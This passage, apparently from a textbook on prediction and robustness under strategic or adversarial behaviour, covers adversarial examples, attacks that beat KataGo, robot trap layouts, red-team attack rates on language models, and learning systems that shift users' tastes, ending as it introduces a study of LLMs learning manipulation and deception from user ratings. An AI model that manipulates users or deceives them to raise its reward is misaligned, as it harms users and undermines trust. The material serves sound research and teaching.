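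Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a bank with two equal-sized groups of borrowers. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would repay if the forecast had no effect. But the forecast affects the interest rate, which in turn affects repayment. The repayment rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50 per cent, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below.

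| | Forecast repayment | Actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% and 16.7% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts come true. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, yet they have a lower error because they push both groups towards more predictable outcomes. As a result, more of the weaker group default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning, and a designer who only minimises error after deployment would choose the optimal model.

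Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when reactions are weak and the loss is well behaved. The gap is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound permits a large gap when ε is large, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the loss after deployment has a single valley, so designers can search for the optimum step by step.

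In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. The hospital example shows how this can happen if accuracy means being right on average. Suppose the model predicts a risk of about 20 per cent for everyone, and chance puts half the patients just above the cut-off for treatment and half just below. Treated patients have a 10 per cent risk and untreated patients a 30 per cent risk. The average is 20 per cent, as predicted, but half the patients go without a treatment that would have helped them.

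### What designers can still promise

Designers who want a guarantee that accounts for people's reactions can collect a new test set while the model is in use. With 100 errors in 10,000 independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality again limits the error rate to 2.2 per cent, this time for D(θ). This guarantee holds only if the designers then leave the model unchanged and people have finished reacting to it. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. This assumption would fail for the hospital staff who gradually learned that the corridor robot always stops. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions that allow for gradual change and for people losing trust in a model after inaccurate predictions.

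Before deployment, the sensitivity provides a weaker guarantee. If the current data come from an old model φ, the expected loss of a new model θ after deployment is at most

loss of θ on the current data + L · ε · ‖θ − φ‖

In the video example, suppose the platform measures the average absolute error, for which L = 1. If it raises the forecast from 1,500 to 1,750 views, the error after the change can exceed the error calculated on the current data by at most 0.5 × 250 = 125 views. But the designers need to know ε, which covers every pair of models, including ones they have never deployed. They can estimate it only by trying different models on people or by making assumptions about how people respond.

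Testing a model on its existing users may not be enough either. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both its current users and the wider population of possible users. In the worst case, current users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so data from current users make the model look accurate when it is wrong about the population. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and find that the more a model changes the world, the less designers can learn about the world from its data. Retraining on the affected sample can still improve the guarantee.

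The bound with L does not work directly for yes-or-no decisions. A single extra mark can turn a fail into a pass, so a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the error. For such decisions, designers need a more detailed account of what people will do.

### A game in which the designer moves first

Hardt and colleagues provide such an account by treating classification as a game between a designer, whom they call Jury, and a person, whom they call Contestant:

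1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.
2. Contestant has features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).
3. Jury succeeds if the decision is right for Contestant's original features x.

Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, and so changes features only if the change costs less than 2. This interaction is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework, and that Jury's best classifier is the performatively optimal model.

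Suppose an exam with a pass mark of 70 correctly separates qualified from unqualified candidates. A coaching company then sells tricks that raise a score by up to 10 marks without teaching the subject. Each mark costs £20, and every candidate who could pass this way is willing to pay. Before the coaching, 2 per cent of candidates are at each mark from 60 to 79. Everyone between 60 and 69 now buys enough marks to pass, so 20 per cent of all candidates pass wrongly. A held-out test set collected before the coaching began could have shown an error rate near zero.

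The examiners can respond by raising the pass mark to 80.

| Mark without coaching | Qualified | Pass mark 70, coaching available | Pass mark 80, with coaching | Pass mark 80, without coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | No | Passes after coaching | Fails | Fails |
| 75 | Yes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 85 | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If everyone who needs coaching buys it, exactly the qualified candidates pass under the new mark. But qualified candidates between 70 and 79 now have to pay £110 on average to learn tricks they didn't need before, and those who refuse because they consider the tricks dishonest fail. Coaching sales are the same as under the old mark, but the buyers are now qualified candidates instead of unqualified ones.

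*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines *social burden* as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted, and finds a trade-off between this burden and the institution's accuracy. In a similar example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the threat of gaming raises a cut-off from 50 to 52, so qualified people at 50 and 51 have to make an extra effort.

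### What the designer must know about people

The examiners' solution depends on knowing that coaching adds 10 marks. If it adds only 5, qualified candidates from 70 to 74 fail, and they make up 10 per cent of all candidates. If it adds 15, unqualified candidates pass again.

Coaching may also help some groups more than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that face the same classifier but different costs for raising their scores, and motivates this with the SAT, which American universities use in admissions. Suppose candidates are qualified if they would score at least 70 without coaching, and that one group can afford coaching worth 10 extra marks and the other only 4. No single pass mark is then right for both groups. A pass mark of 80 suits the richer group but excludes qualified candidates in the poorer group whose uncoached scores are 70 to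 75. Lowering it to 74 would admit them, but also unqualified candidates in the richer group with uncoached scores of 64 to 69.

People also have to know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that most of the theory assumes they know it exactly, and studies people who have to estimate it from examples. If the examiners secretly raise the pass mark to 80 and a candidate with 75 believes it is still 70, the candidate buys no coaching and fails. Secrecy therefore hurts qualified people when the rule depends on their response. Hardt and colleagues add that secrecy isn't a reliable defence against gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions.

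If the designers know the cost function, they can recover much of the original guarantee. They can calculate how each person in a held-out test set would respond to the classifier, apply the classifier to the changed features and count the errors. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the strategic error rate, if people respond as calculated.

Finding a good classifier is harder than testing one. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for *separable* costs, which have the form

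c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here a person's starting point x affects the cost of reaching y only through one number, c₁(x). Whatever classifier Jury publishes, people will aim for the accepted y with the lowest c₂(y). If that lowest value is m, this y is worth reaching for everyone with c₁(x) > m − 2 and for nobody else. Jury therefore only has to choose the best cut-off for c₁(x), however complicated the true difference between qualified and unqualified people is.

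With high probability, the resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as the best possible one against people who respond this way. Even the best possible classifier may be inaccurate, because any classifier will treat a qualified and an unqualified pupil alike if they have the same c₁(x), such as the same number of books at home. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that no efficient method can reliably come close to the best classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore examines more modest searches, in which Jury makes small changes to the classifier until no small change improves it.

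Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it is for spammers to change a review. Their approach did better than a standard classifier, even with a small amount of gaming and considerable errors in that estimate. Since they modelled the gaming, the test doesn't show that real spammers would respond this way.

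### When more data cannot help

In learning theory, a class of classifiers is *learnable* if a learner with enough examples can, with high probability, find a nearly best member of the class. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a learnable class that becomes unlearnable once people respond to the classifier, even when the costs of responding are very simple. The learner has to know who can reach an accepted point, and these groups of people can be far more complicated than the original classifiers. The paper also shows that learnability returns if the classifiers and costs have enough geometric structure. Designers who use an unrestricted class therefore cannot assume that a larger dataset will solve the problem.

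Changing one's features isn't always gaming, though. If candidates gain their 10 marks by studying the subject, someone who rises from 62 to 72 has become qualified, and the pass mark should stay at 70. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers people who really improve, and finds that their ability to do so favours more conservative classifiers, which accept fewer doubtful cases. This is plausibly because unqualified people have a reason to improve if a strict classifier rejects them, and can then be correctly accepted, but have no reason to change if a lenient one accepts them as they are.

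When people can respond to a model by becoming better qualified, learning can be easier than with a fixed dataset, but it can also be harder than when people only game the model. The designer therefore needs to know how much people can change the features the model uses and whether those changes make them better qualified. A dataset of exam marks does not include this information.

### Measuring how people respond

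*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment that measured people's responses, with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Lenders there use records of phone use to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to raise their credit limits. Because regulations prevented the researchers from lending, they built an app that recorded phone use and paid small weekly rewards.

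In some weeks, the app offered no incentive to change behaviour. In others, it offered a random amount for one kind of behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each US cent offered per text, but called only about 0.5 more people for each cent offered per person called during working hours. The number of texts sent is therefore much easier to manipulate. People at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

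Björkegren and colleagues then built these costs into the training. A standard linear rule chooses weights b that predict an outcome y from recorded behaviour x. The robust rule uses the behaviour that people are likely to show once they know the weights:

minimise the average of (y − b₀ − b · (x + C⁻¹b))²

C measures how hard each behaviour is to change. A larger weight gives people more reason to change a behaviour, and they change it more if doing so is easy, so training puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to manipulate.

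In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Only some saw the exact formula and a calculator. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23 per cent on average. The robust rules cut this loss to about 8 per cent.

In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), the researchers have since used the fitted model of behaviour to predict the error of several rules for estimating income, and examined whether a survey could replace the expensive experiment.

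| Rule | Predicted error if secret | Predicted error if disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.572 | $3.876 | 8.5% |
| Robust, costs from a survey | $3.577 | $3.644 | 1.9% |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | $3.584 | $3.591 | 0.2% |

In this model, at least, asking people hypothetical questions provided most of the benefit. Disclosure hardly mattered for rules that estimated intelligence, and even the standard rule's predicted error rose by only 0.3 per cent.

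The experiment is good evidence that designers can measure manipulation and prepare for it. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is elsewhere, because phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in income to begin with, and people may put far more effort into getting a loan than a weekly reward. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer, although the researchers tried to offset this by discussing effective tricks with them beforehand.

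### Reacting to being assessed by a machine

People can change their behaviour even when they don't know the rule. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025) examined how people present themselves when they believe an AI system, rather than a person, is assessing them, as happens in recruitment and university admissions. According to Rotterdam School of Management, job applicants who believed this emphasised their analytical abilities and played down their intuitive and emotional qualities. The research consisted of twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. It included laboratory and field settings and a collaboration with Equalture, a company that offers game-based hiring tests, according to the researchers' article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

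The University of St.Gallen describes the consequences for selection decisions only as potential, and a change in self-presentation need not make the decisions worse. But the change does make a test set less reliable if the candidates in it expected a human assessor. The sensitivity ε would not reveal this, because it compares people's responses to different models. If candidates present themselves the same way to every AI system, ε is zero even though the old interviews come from a different distribution. An employer would need new test interviews with candidates who knew that software would assess them, and would have to repeat the test if candidates' beliefs about such software changed.

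## People who choose inputs to cause errors

Job candidates who present themselves differently when software assesses them want the job, and any mistake the software makes is incidental. A spammer, by contrast, depends on mistakes, because a perfect filter would stop every message. An adversary like this looks for cases the model gets wrong rather than drawing them at random.

Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of spam. The test-set bound in the previous section still holds because it applies to messages drawn at random. But a spammer who tries random messages on a copy of the filter has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that gets through within 100 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance within 459. The spammer can then send that message to everyone, and the filter will let every copy through.

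An adversary can also create errors by changing an input slightly. Suppose a classifier adds up the 150,000 numbers in an image, each between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If every number randomly rises or falls by 0.004, about one step of brightness on a screen, the changes mostly cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 0.015. If an adversary raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the rest by the same 0.004, the total shifts by 6. Neural networks are more complicated, but similar changes often fool them too. Researchers call the altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

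### What the adversary wants and can do

A *threat model* describes the adversary that a defence has to withstand. It has four parts:

- Goal: a spammer may need one particular message to get through, or any message that sells the product.
- Knowledge: the adversary may have the model's internal weights, a copy to test inputs on, or only the model's decisions.
- Permitted changes: a spammer can reword a message but has to keep the link to the shop.
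- Number of attempts: a million tries on a private copy are worth far more than one try on the real filter.

To prove that no permitted change to an input causes an error, a designer has to specify only which changes are permitted and what counts as an error. The adversary's motive doesn't matter, as it didn't for the robot and the saboteur. Nor does it matter how much the adversary knows or how many attempts they get, because no search can find an error that doesn't exist. The rest of the threat model matters when errors do exist and the designer claims only that they are hard to find.

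### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on labelled examples (x, y). *Adversarial training*, in the form that Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave it in 2018, lets an attacker change each example first:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Δ is the set of permitted changes. The inner step finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the changed examples. The safety game between robot and person has a similar structure, but here the adversary chooses only the change, and the example is still drawn at random. A model that does well by this measure could still fail every time against someone who also chooses the example.

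Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network. Training approximates it by changing the input in small steps that raise the loss, so the model learns to resist the changes this search finds. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences. Seven relied on making such searches fail, without removing the errors. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

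Attacks give a lower bound on the error rate that an ideal adversary could cause, and proofs give an upper bound. Suppose an attack causes errors on 3,000 of 10,000 test images, and a proof shows that no permitted change can cause an error on another 5,000. The rate is then between 30 and 50 per cent. Better attacks or proofs can narrow this range. Without the proof, the upper bound would be 100 per cent, however many attacks had failed on the other images.

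### A certificate from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* provides such a proof even for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise in each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network assigns noisy copies to the top class with probability p, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

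R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst network that is consistent with p:

1. If an adversary changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ.
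2. Consider all networks that assign 90 per cent of the original cloud to the top class. The one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 0.64 from the centre of the cloud, and assigns everything on the near side to the top class.
3. After a move of length r towards the boundary, the top class keeps a share Φ((0.64 − r)/0.5) of the copies.
4. This share is 75 per cent for r = 0.3 and reaches 50 per cent at r = 0.64. As long as it is above 50 per cent, no other class can win.

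Designers have to estimate p from a sample. If the network assigns 900 of 1,000 noisy copies to the top class, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.841 on p with 99.9 per cent confidence, which reduces the certified radius to 0.50. With 9,000 out of 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.59. The certificate shows only that the answer won't change within the radius, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius too.

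### How far real adversaries go

A radius of 0.64 is very small for an image of 150,000 numbers. Spread evenly, it allows each number to change by less than half a step of brightness. Changing the three colour values of a single pixel by 0.5 each produces a change of length 0.87, which is outside the certified radius. A sticker that changes 20 by 20 pixels by the same amount produces a change of length about 17.

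Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real adversaries are rarely limited to small changes. Researchers often motivated their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but someone who can reach the sign can also cover it or knock it over. A spammer can write any message that sells the product, even if it looks nothing like an earlier one. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which attackers had to keep their changes too small to notice.

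The objection is to the premise that the adversary stays within the radius, not to the mathematics of the certificate. One reply is that small changes make a good test problem, because a method that fails on them will probably fail on stickers too. That is a reason to do the research, but the certificate still offers no protection against someone who uses a sticker.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

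Board games avoid this objection because their rules define exactly what an opponent may do. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Go as especially favourable for a defender because the best programs play far better than people, an opponent has only a limited set of moves, and every opponent is already trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, almost every time. Their adversary could play only legal moves. It could test positions on KataGo's neural network but not see the network's weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack.

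The adversary was a neural network that learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took only 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass in such positions and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength.

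Both adversaries lose to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so a program's strength against ordinary opponents does not show how it performs in the worst case. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays black in half the games, the value of the game is zero. KataGo's exploitability, on the scale from the section on cautious machines, is then at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Idealised versions of such training lead to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero, but KataGo's training ended far from that point.

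### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which starts a small share of training games from hand-picked positions with rings. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the old network's design caused the vulnerability. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences, and ring attacks worked against each.

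The table gives some of the results. The search column shows how many search steps KataGo uses to look ahead on each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at 64.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, hand-picked positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, hand-picked positions | "Gift" attack, which exploits a rule against repeating positions | 512 | 91% |
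| May 2024, more hand-picked positions | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences did help against familiar attacks. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually losing only a few per cent of games. The defences also increased the computing power needed to attack KataGo when it used deep search. But training the new adversary in the last row took less than 5 per cent as much computing power as training the defended program.

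One of KataGo's developers offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Fights around a ring differ in the size of the ring, the condition of the stones inside it and many other details, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it encounters too few to learn a general rule, and an adversary needs only one combination that KataGo gets wrong.

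In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, which gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the final game, whereas the adversaries played without a handicap. The newspaper describes Shin's play in the final game as calm and territorial, so the match measures KataGo's ordinary strength and does not show whether ring attacks still work.

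### A robot in a rearranged room

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who can leave before the robot starts work, whereas a Go program faces its adversary throughout the game. The robot's adversary can only move objects that are already there, by up to 0.5 m, and can't change the robot's software, cameras or instructions. For example, they might put a heavy object on a book, so that the object falls when the robot pulls the book out to clear the desk.

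Liu and colleagues created 143 types of scene, each in three versions. The robot's usual action is harmless in the normal layout and causes harm in the trap layout. In the control layout, the same objects are in equally unusual places but don't create the hazard. For example, the heavy object is beside the book. The table averages the results for the systems that controlled the robots.

| | Simulation (five systems) | Physical robots (three systems) |
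|---|---|---|
| Harm in control layouts | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Harm in trap layouts | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| Harm in trap layouts, with a guard | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Task done safely in normal layouts | 87.1% | 59.0% |
| Task done safely in normal layouts, with a guard | 82.0% | 58.3% |

The control layouts show that unfamiliar scenes alone do not explain the robots' failures. The hazards were also easy to see, as people judging 30 of the scenes were right about 96 per cent of the time. But Liu and colleagues kept only traps that the usual action sets off, so the 83 per cent figure measures how often robots fail to change their behaviour when an adversary has chosen the layout, not the chance that an untidy room causes harm. Some of the hazards, such as gripping a bottle too loosely, also seem to depend more on the robot than on the layout.

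By the time the robot acts, everything around it follows physical rules and has no goal, so the robot's model can correctly describe it all as environment. But someone arranged the layout with a goal in mind. In the notation of the first section, the person takes a single action h before the task begins that determines the starting state. A worst-case guarantee must cover every layout the person could create. Intent matters only for a statistical guarantee, as with people who step into the robot's path, because a saboteur could make traps common by setting one in every room.

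The corridor robot is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Someone could park a linen trolley at a corner so that the robot sees people only when they are 2 m away. If a person then walks out towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, it hits them at about 1.3 m/s. The person stays within the action bound, but the filter relied on the robot seeing them at 3.9 m. A filter that allows for an unseen person behind the trolley would slow the robot to 0.67 m/s, regardless of who parked the trolley there.

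The guard in the table is a separate model that predicts whether the robot's next action will cause harm and blocks it if so. Liu and colleagues trained it on examples of traps. In simulation, it worked almost as well on types of scene absent from its training, with harm in about 8 per cent of traps. On the physical robots, the harm rate with the guard was still 35 to 50 per cent when an obstacle stood in the path of the robot's arm. The unseen scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, so they don't show how well the guard would work against someone who studied it and looked for layouts it misses, which is the kind of test that KataGo's defences failed.

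### Language models and attackers who adapt

Evaluations of language models also show a large difference between attacks fixed in advance and attacks that adapt to the model's replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

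The same study found that newer models are not always more resistant to attack. The measured attack success rate fell from 5.76 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.72 per cent for its Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 per cent for an update, Fable 5.1, partly because the update refused fewer requests in general. An evaluation of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next version's resistance.

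*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training language models against an attacker that kept learning made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks than training them against a fixed attacker did. This training improved measured resistance but, like the nine rounds of training in Go, does not guarantee a limit on what a new attacker could achieve.

### Limiting effort and expected harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who can't show that misuse is impossible can still argue that it takes so much effort that little harm will result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. A *red team*, a group of testers who play the part of attackers, estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then combines this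 estimate with a model of how many people would make that effort. In its simplest form, the calculation is

expected harm = number of people who try × share who succeed × average harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model to commit fraud, and getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours. If 2 per cent of them persist and succeed, and each causes £50,000 of damage, the expected harm is £1 million a year. If someone then publishes a method that takes ten minutes, and 60 per cent now succeed, the expected harm rises to £30 million a year. The safety case therefore also depends on how quickly the developer notices such a method and responds to it.

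The Go attacks show how much less effort an attack can take once it has been found. Wang and colleagues used up to 14 per cent as much computing power to find their adversaries as was used to train KataGo. Once they had found the ring attack, human experts could carry it out without a computer's help. After publication, a safety case based only on the effort needed to find the attack would have been far too optimistic.

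Developers can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 per cent, and each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting the user banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

An attacker with unlimited attempts and no bans would eventually succeed. With bans, an attacker who can open ten accounts still has an 84 per cent chance of success, and a higher one if they learn from failed attempts.

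Estimates of how much effort an attack takes are uncertain. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the computing power needed to train an adversary that wins. A successful attack shows that the computing power used was enough, but not that less would have failed. Similarly, if a red team needs 40 hours to succeed, a more skilled attacker might need only four. A cautious safety case would assume that some attackers are better than the red team.

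Average harm is also a poor guide when a single success could be catastrophic. With 1,000 attackers a year, keeping the yearly chance of any success below about 1 per cent requires a success rate of no more than 1 in 100,000 per attacker. No red team of realistic size can measure a rate that low. If 100 independent testers all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 30 successes a year.

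## People as part of what a learning system optimises

An attacker changes a model's inputs to get a particular output. A learning system can affect people in a similar way, even if nobody intends it. When its reward depends on how people react, it can increase that reward either by serving them better or by changing them.

Reinforcement learners are prone to this because their standard model, described in the first section, includes people in the rule P(s′ | s, u) for how the environment responds to an action. If the state s includes a user's taste in videos, the learner evaluates a change in that taste like any other change of state, by the reward it leads to.

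### When changing people pays

The argument that a system will learn to influence people has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the person's state, such as their tastes, beliefs or mood.
2. The system's actions affect that state.
3. Training counts the effects of an action over enough steps for a change in the person to pay off.

Suppose a platform recommends two videos in a row, and its reward is the number of minutes watched. At first, a user would watch 6 minutes of a documentary but only 2 minutes of an angry political clip. Watching one clip changes her taste, so she would then watch 12 minutes of another clip but only 3 minutes of a documentary.

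| First video | Second video | Minutes watched | Minutes by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Documentary | 12 | 12 |
| Documentary | Clip | 8 | 8 |
| Clip | Documentary | 5 | 8 |
| Clip | Clip | 14 | 4 |

A recommender that maximises only the next video's minutes shows a documentary. One that maximises total minutes shows two clips, losing 4 minutes on the first video and gaining 6 on the second. This is the worst plan in the table, judged by the taste she started with. The recommender can find this plan without any concept of taste, because trial and error on many users will show that early clips lead to longer viewing.

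A larger initial loss of viewing time only delays the gain. If her taste changed only after ten clips that she didn't watch at all, the platform would lose 60 minutes and come out ahead from the 21st video. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a similar general result for a simple model in which a person has one of two sets of preferences and can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a learner with a long enough horizon will always do best by causing it.

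Designers can try to block any of the premises. They can base the reward on something that the person's state doesn't affect, for instance by rewarding a booking assistant for bookings the airline confirms instead of for users' ratings. But there is no comparable record of whether a film or a piece of advice was good. Designers can also restrict the system's actions, although any recommender that people find useful will have some effect on their tastes.

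They can also train on immediate reward only, which works in the video example. Carroll and colleagues point out that this fails for clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses the platform its users' trust later. A longer horizon would reveal that loss, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

### Training methods that reveal an incentive

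A learner may not behave short-sightedly even if its designer intends it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will receive. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if that behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if enough training would lead the learner to learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* if no amount of training would.

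In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners on immediate reward alone, so they should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the higher rewards when the learners were compared, so they were copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although the reward was the same and each learner was still trained only on immediate reward.

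Some learners cooperated even without this selection. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards produced by its earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits another. It largely worked in these tests but not in their simulated news service. In that simulation, showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made click predictions more accurate and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that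 weaker learners couldn't exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built the influence into the simulation, so the results don't show how large it is on real platforms.

The finding matters outside the laboratory because companies often test several versions of a system on users and keep the one with the best metrics. This is also a form of selection, and it can favour a version that slowly changes its users even if the company trained every version on immediate feedback.

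### Recommenders that move people's tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how far a recommender would shift its users' preferences. The simulated users' tastes could drift towards what they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

The study scored each recommender on engagement, measured against three sets of tastes: the tastes users had at the time, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The random recommender served as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

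| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement and drove users' tastes into one small region. Judged by users' initial tastes, what it showed them had slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The paper calls that reduction slight, but a company might disagree. The penalised recommender's good results on the two measures other than engagement are unsurprising, since its training objective was the sum of all three.

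A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained against this model did almost as well. The model overestimated the total score of the recommender without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

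The study shows that designers could check for such shifts in users' tastes before deploying a recommender, at least if real tastes are as easy to model as simulated ones. The researchers set up the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes. The penalty also counts against a recommender that introduces someone to music they come to love, because it applies to any departure from the reference tastes.

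### Language models trained on users' ratings

Language models can be optimised for thumbs-up ratings, much as other systems are optimised for minutes watched. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, other language models playing users rated them, and training made highly rated replies more likely. The team used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to generate about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

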